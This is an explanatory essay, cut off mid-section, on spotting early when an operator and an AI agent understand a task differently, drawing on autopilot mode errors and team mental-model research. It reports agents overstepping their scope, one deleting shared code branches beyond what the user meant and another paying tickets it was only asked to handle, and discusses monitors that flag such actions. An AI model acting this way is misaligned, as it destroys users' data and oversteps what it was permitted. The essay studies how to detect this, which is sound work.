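# Detecting early that a human and an AI agent understand a task differently

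## What a mismatch is and what counts as an early sign

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking on web pages. The person who gives it the task, the operator, usually describes it in a sentence or two of ordinary language and then turns to other work. Sometimes the operator means one task and the agent competently starts on a different one. Pilots had this problem with autopilots, and members of human teams had it with each other, long before language models existed. The mismatch does little harm if someone notices it in the first minute, but it can do a lot if nobody notices until the end.

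Suppose an operator at a mail-order firm tells an agent to "clean up the duplicate customer records". She wants a list of records that seem to describe the same customer, so that a colleague can check them. The agent thinks she wants the extras deleted. It first reads the customer table and counts the rows that share an email address, as she would have wanted. It then drafts a command that removes all but the newest record in each group, and runs it.

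The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real case. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

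### The five parts of a task interpretation

A task interpretation is what someone takes the task to be. It has five parts, and the operator and the agent can differ in any of them.

| Part | The operator's version | The agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out which records may be duplicates | Have a table without duplicates |
| Scope | Customers added in the spring import | Every customer, archived ones included |
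| Constraints | No customer may lose any order history | Keep the newest record in each group |
| Permitted actions | Read the table, write a new file | Anything the database account allows |
| Test of completion | A colleague can check the list by hand | A search for duplicates finds none |

A mismatch is a difference in one or more of these parts that would change what the agent does. If the operator pictures a spreadsheet formula and the agent writes a script that produces the same list, the difference doesn't count as a mismatch.

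Operators care about the other parts of a task too, although the goal gets most of the attention. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether coding agents obey developers' stated requirements, includes a catalogue of such requirements drawn from real exchanges between developers and agents. Of the 2,836 constraints in the finished test, 518 limit the scope of changes, 371 govern tool use and 530 concern testing. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) lists ways in which conversations with AI assistants go wrong. It has one label for misreading what the user wants and another for output that is technically plausible but departs from the workflow or conventions the user had assumed. Either failure is a mismatch if it changes the work.

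Many mismatches begin with an underspecified instruction, meaning one that fits several tasks whose results would differ in ways the operator cares about. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request about overdue tickets, and the agent pays the tickets. The paper distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of the words themselves. Whether a request is underspecified also depends on the context. If the mail-order firm had sent the same sentence every month and always received a list, the sentence would be clear enough. Mismatches can also occur when the wording is clear. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent proposes to send Daniel $30.

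### What only looks like a mismatch

An agent can understand a task correctly and still do it badly. For example, it might set out to make the list but use a matching rule that misses everyone who has changed their email address. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its definition of an aligned action, which must serve the user's instruction, have no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and make sense as a contribution to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful attempt can meet all three conditions.

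There is some evidence that understanding a task and being good at it really do come apart. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (a POMDP is a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information), gave 14 language models shopping tasks. With the task fully specified, every model scored between 81% and 88%. Then a simulated customer opened with something as vague as needing a thing "to keep him busy", and the model could ask questions before it committed itself. On average the models ranked the right product first among 15 candidates 22% of the time, where guessing would manage about 7%. Since the wrong products came from the same search results as the right one, the drop overstates the failure of understanding. The spread is more telling. Models that were nearly level on the specified task ranged from 8% to 54% at finding out which task it was. (They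 belong to the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which newer models have since replaced.)

It is harder to tell whether a broken rule reflects a mismatch. If the operator says to leave the archive alone, and the agent registers this but edits the archive anyway because that is the quickest route, they understood the task in the same way. Zhu and colleagues sorted 20,726 failures by apparent cause and attributed 38.2% to constraints the agent had not perceived, roughly 13% to constraints it had misunderstood, and 21.9% to constraints it had given too low a priority. Only the first two groups are mismatches, because in the third the agent understood the constraint but put something else first. However, a language model inferred these causes afterwards from the text of the constraint and a judge's reasoning, and a broken rule can leave the same log whatever the cause.

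Anthropic attributes the deleted branches to both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness, which it defines as understanding the user's goal but taking more initiative than the user would approve. Both descriptions can be right when the five parts are considered separately, with the user and the agent agreeing on the goal but differing on the scope. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found misread intent in about 27% of the episodes in which a developer objected. It has separate labels for faulty work, violated constraints and overreach, and allows one episode to have several labels.

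Operators also change their minds. The operator in our example may have wanted the duplicates removed at first and decided against it later. In that case the agent understood the task correctly when it started, and its first actions could not have revealed a mismatch because there wasn't one yet. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) interrupted web agents partway through their tasks with three kinds of message: an added requirement, a correction to a mistaken request, and the withdrawal of a detail. By the definition above, the correction is not a change of mind. The operator meant the right thing all along but typed the wrong one, so the mismatch was there from the first step. An added requirement could be a change of mind or an existing mismatch, depending on what the operator had in mind when the agent acted, which message logs seldom record.

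### Common ground

The operator and the agent can't see each other's interpretation of the task. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people handle the same difficulty in conversation. It defines common ground as what two people mutually know, believe and assume. To add something to it, a speaker must not only say it but also have evidence that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. People ordinarily look for positive evidence, such as a nod, steady attention, or a next turn that fits, rather than settling for the absence of complaints. In one of the chapter's examples, Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico immediately reveals the misunderstanding by asking where to meet him. An agent's first actions are its next turn in this sense, and can reveal a misunderstanding in the same way. Its polite acknowledgements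 are weaker evidence, because an agent that replies "OK, I'll clean up the duplicates" would have written the same thing under either reading of the task. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) warns that a language model can produce the outward signs of grounding, such as picking up its partner's wording, without any shared plan or goal behind them.

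### When an action is evidence

That last point generalises. An action is evidence of a mismatch only if it is more probable when there is a mismatch than when there is none, and the measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the action given a mismatch ÷ probability of the action given no mismatch

Likelihood ratios are common in medicine, and *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) explains how to use them. Multiplying the odds of a condition before a test by the likelihood ratio of the result gives the odds after the test. In the paper's example, 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked heavily for decades, compared with 1.4% of patients without it. The ratio is about 20, so if the probability of disease was 10% before asking about smoking, learning that a patient has this history raises it to 69%.

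In the customer records example, the agent is equally likely to read the customer table whether it means to list the duplicates or delete them. The likelihood ratio of this step is 1, so an observer learns nothing from seeing it. The agent is more likely to draft a delete command if there is a mismatch. In this example, the invented probability is 0.6 with a mismatch, since some agents would merge or hide the records instead. Without one it is 0.05, since an agent that understood the task might still add a command for the colleague to use later. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12.

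The probability of a mismatch after seeing the draft depends on both that factor of 12 and the base rate, which is how common mismatches are to begin with. If 20% of such requests end in a mismatch, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the draft multiplies them by 12 to give 3 to 1, or 75%. If the base rate is 5%, the odds go from 1 to 19 up to 12 to 19, or about 39%, so the same command from the same agent is more likely than not to be harmless. In 1,000 runs with a 5% base rate, 30 of the 50 mismatches produce the draft, and so do 47 or 48 of the 950 sound runs.

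Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson argued that the rate of false alarms is what limits such software, because ordinary traffic so heavily outnumbers attacks.

Not seeing the draft is also evidence, though weaker. With a 20% base rate, 80 of the 840 runs without a draft are still mismatches, so the probability of a mismatch falls only to just under 10%. An observer also can't simply multiply the ratios of successive signs. An agent planning a deletion may first check that a backup exists and then draft the command, but if most agents that check go on to draft the command, the second sign adds less than its own ratio suggests.

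The main difficulty in practice is estimating the two probabilities. Robotics researchers can compute them by using a cost function to compare alternative movements. For an agent working on a database, someone has to estimate them by counting actions in runs where the operator's meaning is known.

### Hit rates, false alarms and AUROC

For a sign that is either present or absent, the two probabilities are called the hit rate, which is the share of mismatches that the sign flags (0.6 for the delete command), and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound runs that it wrongly flags (0.05). The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Most real detectors can catch more mismatches by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Anthropic reports that the first stage of a two-stage check on its agent's actions catches 93.4% of overeager actions and wrongly stops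 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.4% and the hit rate to 83%, so the likelihood ratio rises from about 11 to about 200. But the hit rates come from only 52 overeager actions, and the false-alarm rates are for single actions. If errors were independent, a run with 100 checked actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, even at 0.4%.

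Some studies instead report precision, the share of flags that are right, which depends on how common misaligned actions are. The best detector that Ning and colleagues tested caught 76.8% of misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its flags were right. In that test, 1,000 of the 2,264 actions were misaligned. These counts imply a false-alarm rate of about 7% and a likelihood ratio of about 11. At those rates, if one action in twenty were misaligned, about 37% of the detector's flags would be right.

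A monitor, a program that watches the agent, often gives each run a risk score and leaves someone else to set the threshold for raising an alarm. The usual summary of how well these scores work is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the monitor scores a random bad run as riskier than a random good one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A monitor that checked only for the delete command would score about 0.78, and one that checked only for reading the table would score 0.5. AUROC does not change with the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors, but for the same reason an operator cannot tell from it how far to trust a particular alarm.

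### Information, attention and time

All of these measures concern whether the action carries the information, but people can often fail to notice it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent and approved its commands as they went. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command, so the danger was visible on the screen in every case. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for the automatic check. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so developers guarding their own code may well do better.

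A sign must also come early enough to act on. An early action is anything the agent does or says, including a plan, a question or a stated assumption, before the first step that is hard to undo. The time left is the interval between the sign and that step, and it can be measured in seconds, in actions or as a share of the run. For the customer records, this time depends less on the agent's speed than on what has to happen between drafting the command and running it. If the agent must wait for approval, the operator has as long as she likes to check the draft, but if it drafts and runs the command in one go, she has no time to use the draft, even though it is just as informative.

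A monitor that sees the full record of a run (its trajectory) usually has more evidence than one that sees only the part completed so far (a prefix), but waiting leaves less time to prevent harm. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the run the monitor had seen and whether harm, such as the loss of customer records, could still be prevented at that point.

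## Airline pilots and autopilot modes

In an airliner, less than a minute can pass between the first sign of a mismatch between pilot and autopilot and the resulting harm. An autopilot is far simpler than an AI agent. It flies in one of a limited number of modes, and the mode determines which quantity it controls and the target for it. On the MD-88, for example, one mode climbs at a set number of feet per minute, another climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant, and a third holds the current altitude. The pilot picks the mode with a button and sets the target with a dial.

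When two autopilot modes share a dial, the same turn can give very different instructions depending on the mode. A pilot makes a mode error by setting a value meant for one mode while the autopilot is in another.

Modes also change without a command from the pilot. An autopilot climbing towards its assigned altitude switches to a levelling-off mode as it gets close. On the Boeing 737-300, if the pilot demands too steep a climb, the autopilot leaves the vertical-speed mode for one that protects the airspeed. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that mode awareness in such a cockpit requires the pilot to know which mode is active, what it will make the aircraft do, and which mode will come next.

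An automation surprise occurs when an aircraft does something its crew did not expect. According to Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, it starts with a wrong input or an unnoticed mode change, which creates a mismatch between what the automation is set to do and what the crew thinks it is set to do. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, when it flies through its target altitude or past the point where it should have started down. By then there may be too little time to recover.

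### The crash near Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud when it flew into a mountainside 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the final descent almost second by second.

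The approach required a 3.3-degree descent, which the captain had worked out aloud from the chart. Pilots could set the A320's autopilot to descend at a given angle or a given vertical speed. A button switched between the two modes, but both used the same knob and display window. Thirty-three clicks of the knob set 3.3 degrees in angle mode and 3,300 feet per minute in vertical-speed mode, about four times the rate the crew needed. The window showed "3.3" in angle mode and "33" in vertical-speed mode, and the letters naming the mode were a third the size of the digits.

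No recorder on board stored the mode, so the investigators had to infer it from how the aircraft moved. When the commanded vertical speed is far from the current one, the autopilot limits how hard it pushes the nose down. Every descent command beyond about 1,050 feet per minute therefore starts the same way, and the commands differ only in how long the push lasts. The autopilot eases off as the aircraft nears the commanded speed. In the recording, it eased off 21 seconds into the descent, at about 2,250 feet per minute, which matched a simulation of a 3,300 feet per minute command. In angle mode, even the steepest angle on the dial would have made the autopilot ease off earlier and the aircraft descend more slowly. The investigators concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode.

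An observer in the cockpit could have noticed a problem sooner, because the descent was still steepening after twenty seconds. The descent the crew wanted, at about 800 feet per minute, would have settled after about twelve. But the body mainly senses changes in acceleration, so a push that only lasts longer than expected is easy to miss. There were other signs on the instruments.

| Seconds before impact | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
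|---|---|---|
| 58 | The descent begins, and a box highlights the new mode for ten seconds | Neither pilot mentions the mode |
| 44 | The descent passes 1,000 feet per minute | No comment |
| About 40 | The vertical-speed reading turns amber | The co-pilot confirms that the landing gear is down |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the correct approach path | No comment |
| 28 | The airspeed nears the limit for the flaps | The captain extends the airbrakes |
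| 16 | The aircraft is about 500 feet too low | The captain says "we'll have to watch it doesn't descend" |
| 1 | A recorded voice calls out 200 feet | No recorded reaction |

For the first 26 seconds the aircraft was not below its proper path, so checking its height would not have raised concern. The mode display would have revealed the problem, but a pilot could read it only by looking almost straight at it. The main flight display showed the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected rate of descent. It also had two crossed bars that show how well the aircraft is following its commands. These were centred because the aircraft was doing exactly what the autopilot's settings required. A display that compares behaviour with the command can't show that the command is wrong, and neither can an AI agent's progress report if the agent measures progress against its own reading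 of the task.

The captain noticed the rising airspeed and slowed the aircraft down without asking why it was speeding up. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and both were new to the A320, with about 160 and 60 hours on it.

The cause remains uncertain. The investigating commission rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain believed the autopilot was in angle mode because he had forgotten to press the mode button or had pressed an identical one next to the knob. In the other, he knew the mode but set the number from his briefing without thinking. The commission thought a fault in the control panel "not very probable", but could not rule it out because a panel on another A320 passed on wrong values eight months later. Only the first explanation describes a mode error in the strict sense. In all three explanations, the crew failed to notice the result.

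The commission also could not show that the layout of the controls caused the accident. According to the Aviation Safety Network's accident database, it concluded that their design could have contributed. Flight International reports that the interface has since changed.

Instructors saw such errors fairly frequently in A320 training, and pilots generally corrected them quickly. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism used reported incidents to estimate that errors went unnoticed for some time roughly once per 100,000 flying hours, about ten times the rate of the known panel fault. The estimate is more than thirty years old and leaves out any errors that crews did not report.

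### What pilots missed in simulators

An accident report starts from a case in which detection failed, whereas an experiment can present the same event to many pilots and count how many cope. Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training for the type. During the flight, the experimenters changed clearances, made instruments fail and asked the pilots what the automation would do next.

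Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines back to take-off power unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Three of them noticed the omission when asked about it directly, and two said they would hold the levers back by hand. Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that appear during the take-off roll. Seven didn't know how to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams, although a pilot might have to leave it at once to avoid another aircraft.

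Some of the errors were actions rather than answers. Eight pilots engaged the approach mode without first lowering the altitude setting, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. Later, the experimenters cut the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only cue on the main display was that some symbols vanished, though a warning flag also appeared on a standby instrument. Some pilots who were looking straight at the main display took several minutes to notice, though the experimenters did not time this precisely. An operator who waits for an agent to ask a question must likewise notice that something is missing, in this case the question.

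These counts probably reflect what pilots understood more than how often they would come to harm. Several of the tests were questions, and each pilot flew with an instructor who left the automation to them, whereas an airline crew has two people to catch a mistake. However, the pilots were often unaware of what they didn't know, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The two researchers later ran a full-mission simulation on the A320, whose automation is more autonomous. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed more often to step in late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more by itself and its parts were more closely linked.

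None of this settles whether pilots fail to look at the mode display or look but fail to understand it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study in which a team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois recorded pilots' eye movements to try to find out. Ten captains and ten first officers, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Planned events included a late runway change that deleted the take-off speeds, and instructions from air traffic control that took the aircraft out of its programmed modes. Three times, the experimenters also falsified a mode annunciation, the short label that shows which mode is active, to see whether the pilot would notice.

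The pilots watched basic quantities such as speed and altitude much more than they watched the mode annunciations. They frequently failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and frequently missed changes the automation made on its own. In other cases they looked at the annunciation but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour. A pilot who doesn't know what a mode does learns little from reading its label. Researchers now commonly cite *Sarter et al.* (2007), which reported these results, as a warning against treating a glance as proof of awareness. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites it for that purpose, and adds that a pilot can also be aware of something without having looked at it.

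### Searching for surprises before anyone flies

Simulator studies are expensive and cover only the situations that someone thought to include. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, has a computer search for these problems instead. His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions.

One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there, and chose a climb rate of about 2,000 feet per minute. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically switched to its levelling-off mode, called altitude capture, and disarmed the capture function because the capture had begun. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to vertical-speed mode with nothing armed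 to stop the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain's diagnosis was wrong, because the function had armed and then disarmed. The only sign of danger was that a word disappeared from the mode display a tenth of a second before the critical adjustment, too late for anyone to read the change in time.

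Rushby describes the autopilot and the pilot's beliefs as two state machines. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it between them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Write down the autopilot. Here it has two variables: its mode (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold) and whether capture is armed.
2. Write down what a reasonable pilot would believe. Here that is a single yes or no: will the aircraft stop at the assigned altitude? The answer becomes yes when the pilot arms capture, and goes back to no only when the aircraft arrives or the pilot presses the button again.
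3. State when the two agree. The pilot should expect the aircraft to stop exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is already in altitude capture.
4. Let a program try every order of events, including the pilot's button presses and the aircraft's getting near its altitude or reaching it, until the rule breaks or there are no new states to explore.

On a late-1990s computer, the program found a violation in about a quarter of a second.

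| Event | Mode | Capture armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft gets near the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

These three events are a simplified version of the crew's mistake, and in this model no sequence of one or two events breaks the rule. After the second event, the autopilot has changed but the pilot's belief is still correct. The third event makes that belief false, though the same event would have been harmless before the autopilot changed.

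The method is also useful for testing repairs. Two other researchers had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found that pressing the altitude-hold button now cancelled the capture without the pilot expecting it. After he corrected that, the program found that if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during levelling-off, the pilot would think the capture was cancelled while the aircraft continued it. Rushby then made a third change, so that the autopilot ignored the capture button during levelling-off, and the program found no more surprises.

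Real pilots have trouble with the same piece of logic. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written accounts of automation behaving unexpectedly and asked for the cause. In one account, the autopilot was starting to level off when the controller assigned a lower altitude. The pilot set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing. Of the 89 pilots who answered this question, 49% gave only sound explanations and 42% gave no sound explanation. Across the five accounts, the share giving only sound explanations ranged from 21% to 83%. Flying experience made no measurable difference. Pilots answering the questionnaire already knew that something odd had happened, so recognising the problem in flight is presumably harder.

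Rushby's search shows that a disagreement is possible but does not estimate how likely one is, so it yields no hit rate or likelihood ratio. It also depends on the belief that the analyst wrote down, and Rushby does not claim that his simplified autopilot matches the real one. The model does not cover attention, which was the main problem at Strasbourg. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined the search with simulations of pilots and aircraft over time.

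### Countermeasures

Airlines tell pilots to call out mode changes. They also tell them to confirm each selection on the mode display, which shows what the autopilot is doing, rather than trust the switch, which shows only what the pilot asked for. Rushby's model gives this second rule some support. He added a forgetful pilot whose belief could flip at random, and then a light that was on whenever capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the program found no action after which pilot and autopilot disagreed. But the model assumes that the pilot always looks, and the eye-tracking study found that pilots often don't.

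Calling out mode changes has a similar weakness. Air Inter required it, yet on the Strasbourg flight neither pilot announced the mode change at the start of the descent. A callout also adds nothing if the pilot says what they meant to select instead of reading the display. The accident doesn't show how well callouts work when crews make them properly, and neither the 737 nor the 747 experiment compared crews with and without them.

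Another approach is to show where the aircraft is going instead of naming its mode. The A320's navigation screen showed a detailed overhead view of the route but no side view of the descent. Vakil and Hansman (2000), in *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, propose adding a side view, along with better training and a design process that begins with a model simple enough to teach. Pilots in their survey often listed altitude changes among the transitions they found hard to follow. A side view would help with a mode error because pilots would not have to work out the mode's consequences from its name, which some pilots in the eye-tracking study did not do.

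The countermeasure with the clearest record is the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the aircraft is closing on the terrain too fast, whatever the autopilot's settings. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism describes two similar incidents in which this alarm alerted the crew to the wrong descent mode. The Air Inter aircraft didn't have this system because the airline considered the false alarms too frequent. The commission calculated that the alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. That would have left enough time to stop the descent, since pilots need five or six seconds to react and the autopilot then needs about seven.

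Even so, the commission declined to say that the alarm would have saved the aircraft. At one large airline, crews had continued the approach after 60% of some 300 such alarms. On the Strasbourg approach, an older version of the system would have sounded falsely for two minutes before the descent began, and pilots would have known from their charts to expect it. The commission thought it extremely unlikely that the crew would have responded to the real alarm in those conditions. It thought a response highly likely if the airline had redesigned its approaches to avoid false alarms and trained its crews to climb at every warning. With the same 18 seconds to spare, the chance of a response therefore depended on the false-alarm rate and on what crews had learned to do when the alarm sounded.

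### How far the comparison goes

A misunderstanding with an AI agent can be harder to catch than one with an autopilot, because pilots train for months and watch their instruments as part of their job, whereas someone who delegates work to an agent has often turned to something else. It can also be easier to catch, because an agent can state its understanding of the task in a sentence, whereas the A320 showed only an abbreviation and a number. The operator can then correct the agent, much as a controller corrects a pilot who reads back the wrong altitude.

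The larger difference is that a request in ordinary language has no complete list of possible readings. On the A320, "33" could mean two things, the manual listed both, and a pilot who suspected a mistake knew which other mode to check for. Rushby's repaired autopilot had seven reachable states, so a program could visit them all. For the customer records, an analyst could write down two readings of the request, listing the duplicates and deleting them, and see that they diverge when the agent drafts its command. But the agent might instead merge the records, which a search through those two readings would never find.

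## Human teams and shared mental models

Members of human teams also give each other work in ordinary language, and experienced teams often need very few words. In 1990 the psychologists Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that such teams have a shared mental model. A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, which lets them explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. If teammates' models overlap or fit together, each can predict without asking what the others will do and need.

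Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, describe four mental models that, in theory, an effective team shares: models of the equipment, the task, how members interact, and the members' skills and weaknesses. Later researchers combined equipment and task into a taskwork model, and interaction and members into a teamwork model. Most parts of a task interpretation, such as its goal and scope, belong to taskwork. Permitted actions belong partly to teamwork, because they depend on who may decide what. For example, an assistant can know which customer records are duplicates and still wrongly believe that deleting them is his decision.

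Teammates can also have similar models that are wrong. The person who delegates a task decides its goal, so an assistant who agrees with her about the goal is right about it. But they can agree about a fact and both be wrong. The operator and her assistant may both believe that one email address means one customer, although families often share an address. Comparing their models would not reveal this mistake, because the models match.

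### Measuring similarity

Researchers usually measure similarity by asking each member how closely pairs of concepts are related. Suppose the operator at the mail-order firm gives the clean-up to a human assistant, and a researcher asks both to rate six pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). These ratings are invented.

| Pair of concepts | Operator | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate records and deleting | 2 | 7 |
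| Duplicate records and checking by hand | 7 | 3 |
| Duplicate records and email addresses | 5 | 5 |
| Deleting and checking by hand | 3 | 2 |
| Deleting and email addresses | 1 | 1 |
| Checking by hand and email addresses | 6 | 6 |

One measure of similarity is the correlation between the two columns. Both columns average 4. In the first row, the operator is 2 below her average and the assistant is 3 above his, which gives a product of −6. The products for all six rows add up to 7. The squared distances from the average add up to 28 in each column, so the correlation is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25. A correlation of 1 would mean the same pattern of ratings, and 0 no relation between them.

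Many studies first turn each person's ratings into a network, using a program called Pathfinder. The program removes the link between two concepts if another path connects them and every link on that path has a higher rating. The operator's network has checking by hand at its centre, linked to the other three concepts. The assistant's network is a chain that runs from deleting to duplicate records, then to email addresses, then to checking by hand. Of the five links that appear in either network, one appears in both.

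Lim and Klein studied 71 combat teams in the Singapore army, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Every member rated all 91 pairs of 14 statements about taskwork, and another 91 pairs about teamwork. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared these ratings with the averaged ratings of three army captains. The captains did not fully agree with each other, with an average similarity of 0.71 on taskwork and 0.59 on teamwork. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six military tasks. Teams whose members had more similar mental models of either taskwork or teamwork scored higher, as did teams with more accurate models.

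### What similar models predict

In *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulation. The students filled in ratings separately, and a network program compared them to measure how similar their mental models were. Pairs with more similar models, whether of the task or of the team, later worked together better and performed better. Similarity had no significant direct link with performance once the analysis accounted for how well the pairs coordinated, cooperated and communicated. The effects of mental models should therefore show in how people work together, which is encouraging for an observer who can't see the models themselves.

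In 2010 DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus published two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The larger, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, covers 65 studies and 3,738 teams. It includes research on shared mental models and on whether members know who knows what. The correlations below are corrected for unreliable measurement.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with teamwork behaviour | Correlation with performance |
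|---|---|---|
| Similar mental models | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Accurate mental models | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Knowledge of who knows what | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| All of these together | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The smaller analysis, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, covers 23 studies and 1,511 teams. Across them, shared mental models correlated at 0.22 with teamwork behaviour and 0.33 with performance.

These relationships are real but modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that when we pick two teams at random, the one with more similar models performs better about 60% of the time. The correlations also don't show whether similar models or good performance came first, since teams that coordinate well have more chances to develop similar models. The high figures for knowing who knows what suggest that teammates can work well with different knowledge if they know who has the knowledge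 they lack. An operator doesn't need to understand database commands as well as her assistant does, but the assistant has to know to ask her about the customers.

### Why these measures give no early warning

Filling in a questionnaire with 91 pairs takes people away from their work. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that such methods are least practical in disaster response, military and medical teams, where shared models probably matter most and change quickly. Simple agree-or-disagree scales are faster. In the smaller meta-analysis, scores on these scales predicted performance, with a correlation of 0.39, but showed no link with how the team worked together.

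A more basic problem is that the questionnaires measure general knowledge. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas treat shared models as something team members must still turn into awareness of the current situation. The combat teams rated statements about maintaining weapons and trusting one another. Two soldiers could agree on all of these statements and still understand a specific order differently.

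A single similarity score can also hide a serious disagreement. In the invented ratings, nearly all of the difference comes from two of the six pairs. If the questionnaire had 91 pairs, and the operator and her assistant agreed on the other 89 with a similar spread of ratings, the correlation would be about 0.95, but the assistant would still delete the records. If the researcher had left deleting out of the concepts, the score would not reflect the disagreement at all.

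Some measures are available only after the work is over, too late to prevent errors in it. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, describes a study of 41 pilots in 203 flight-simulator sessions. After each session, the pilots reported how "in sync" they had felt with their co-pilot, and these reports predicted the instructors' ratings of the crew.

### The first minutes of a new crew

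A team's conversation can be observed from the start. In *Setting the tone*, Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012) studied 18 newly formed flight crews during their first 15 to 20 minutes together. Earlier studies they cite gave them reason to look that early. In one, exchanges of less than a minute at a project team's first meeting set patterns that lasted for half of its twelve-week project. In another, a captain's behaviour in the first moments set the tone for the whole flight and for later ones.

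Psych Safety's *Setting the Tone*, a summary of the study, reports that each crew consisted of two licensed pilots who had never flown as part of a crew. The researchers observed them preparing for their first simulated flight together and sorted what the pilots said into categories such as commands, suggestions, questions, answers, disagreements and laughter. A program then searched for recurring sequences, such as a question followed by an answer.

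The crews that went on to be more effective had conversation patterns that varied less in length and complexity and involved more back-and-forth between the two pilots. Zijlstra and colleagues argue that predictable conversation saves time and reduces uncertainty. A co-pilot who makes long suggestions during one task and stays silent during a similar one leaves the captain unsure what to expect.

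This result shows that the first 15 minutes contain some information about what follows, but 18 crews are too few to estimate reliably how much. The study also compared good crews with poor ones, rather than moments of misunderstanding with moments of understanding. Two pilots can have a regular conversation about the wrong runway. An instructor might therefore use such patterns to decide which crew to watch, but would need other evidence to tell what the crew had misunderstood.

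### Offering information and repeating it back

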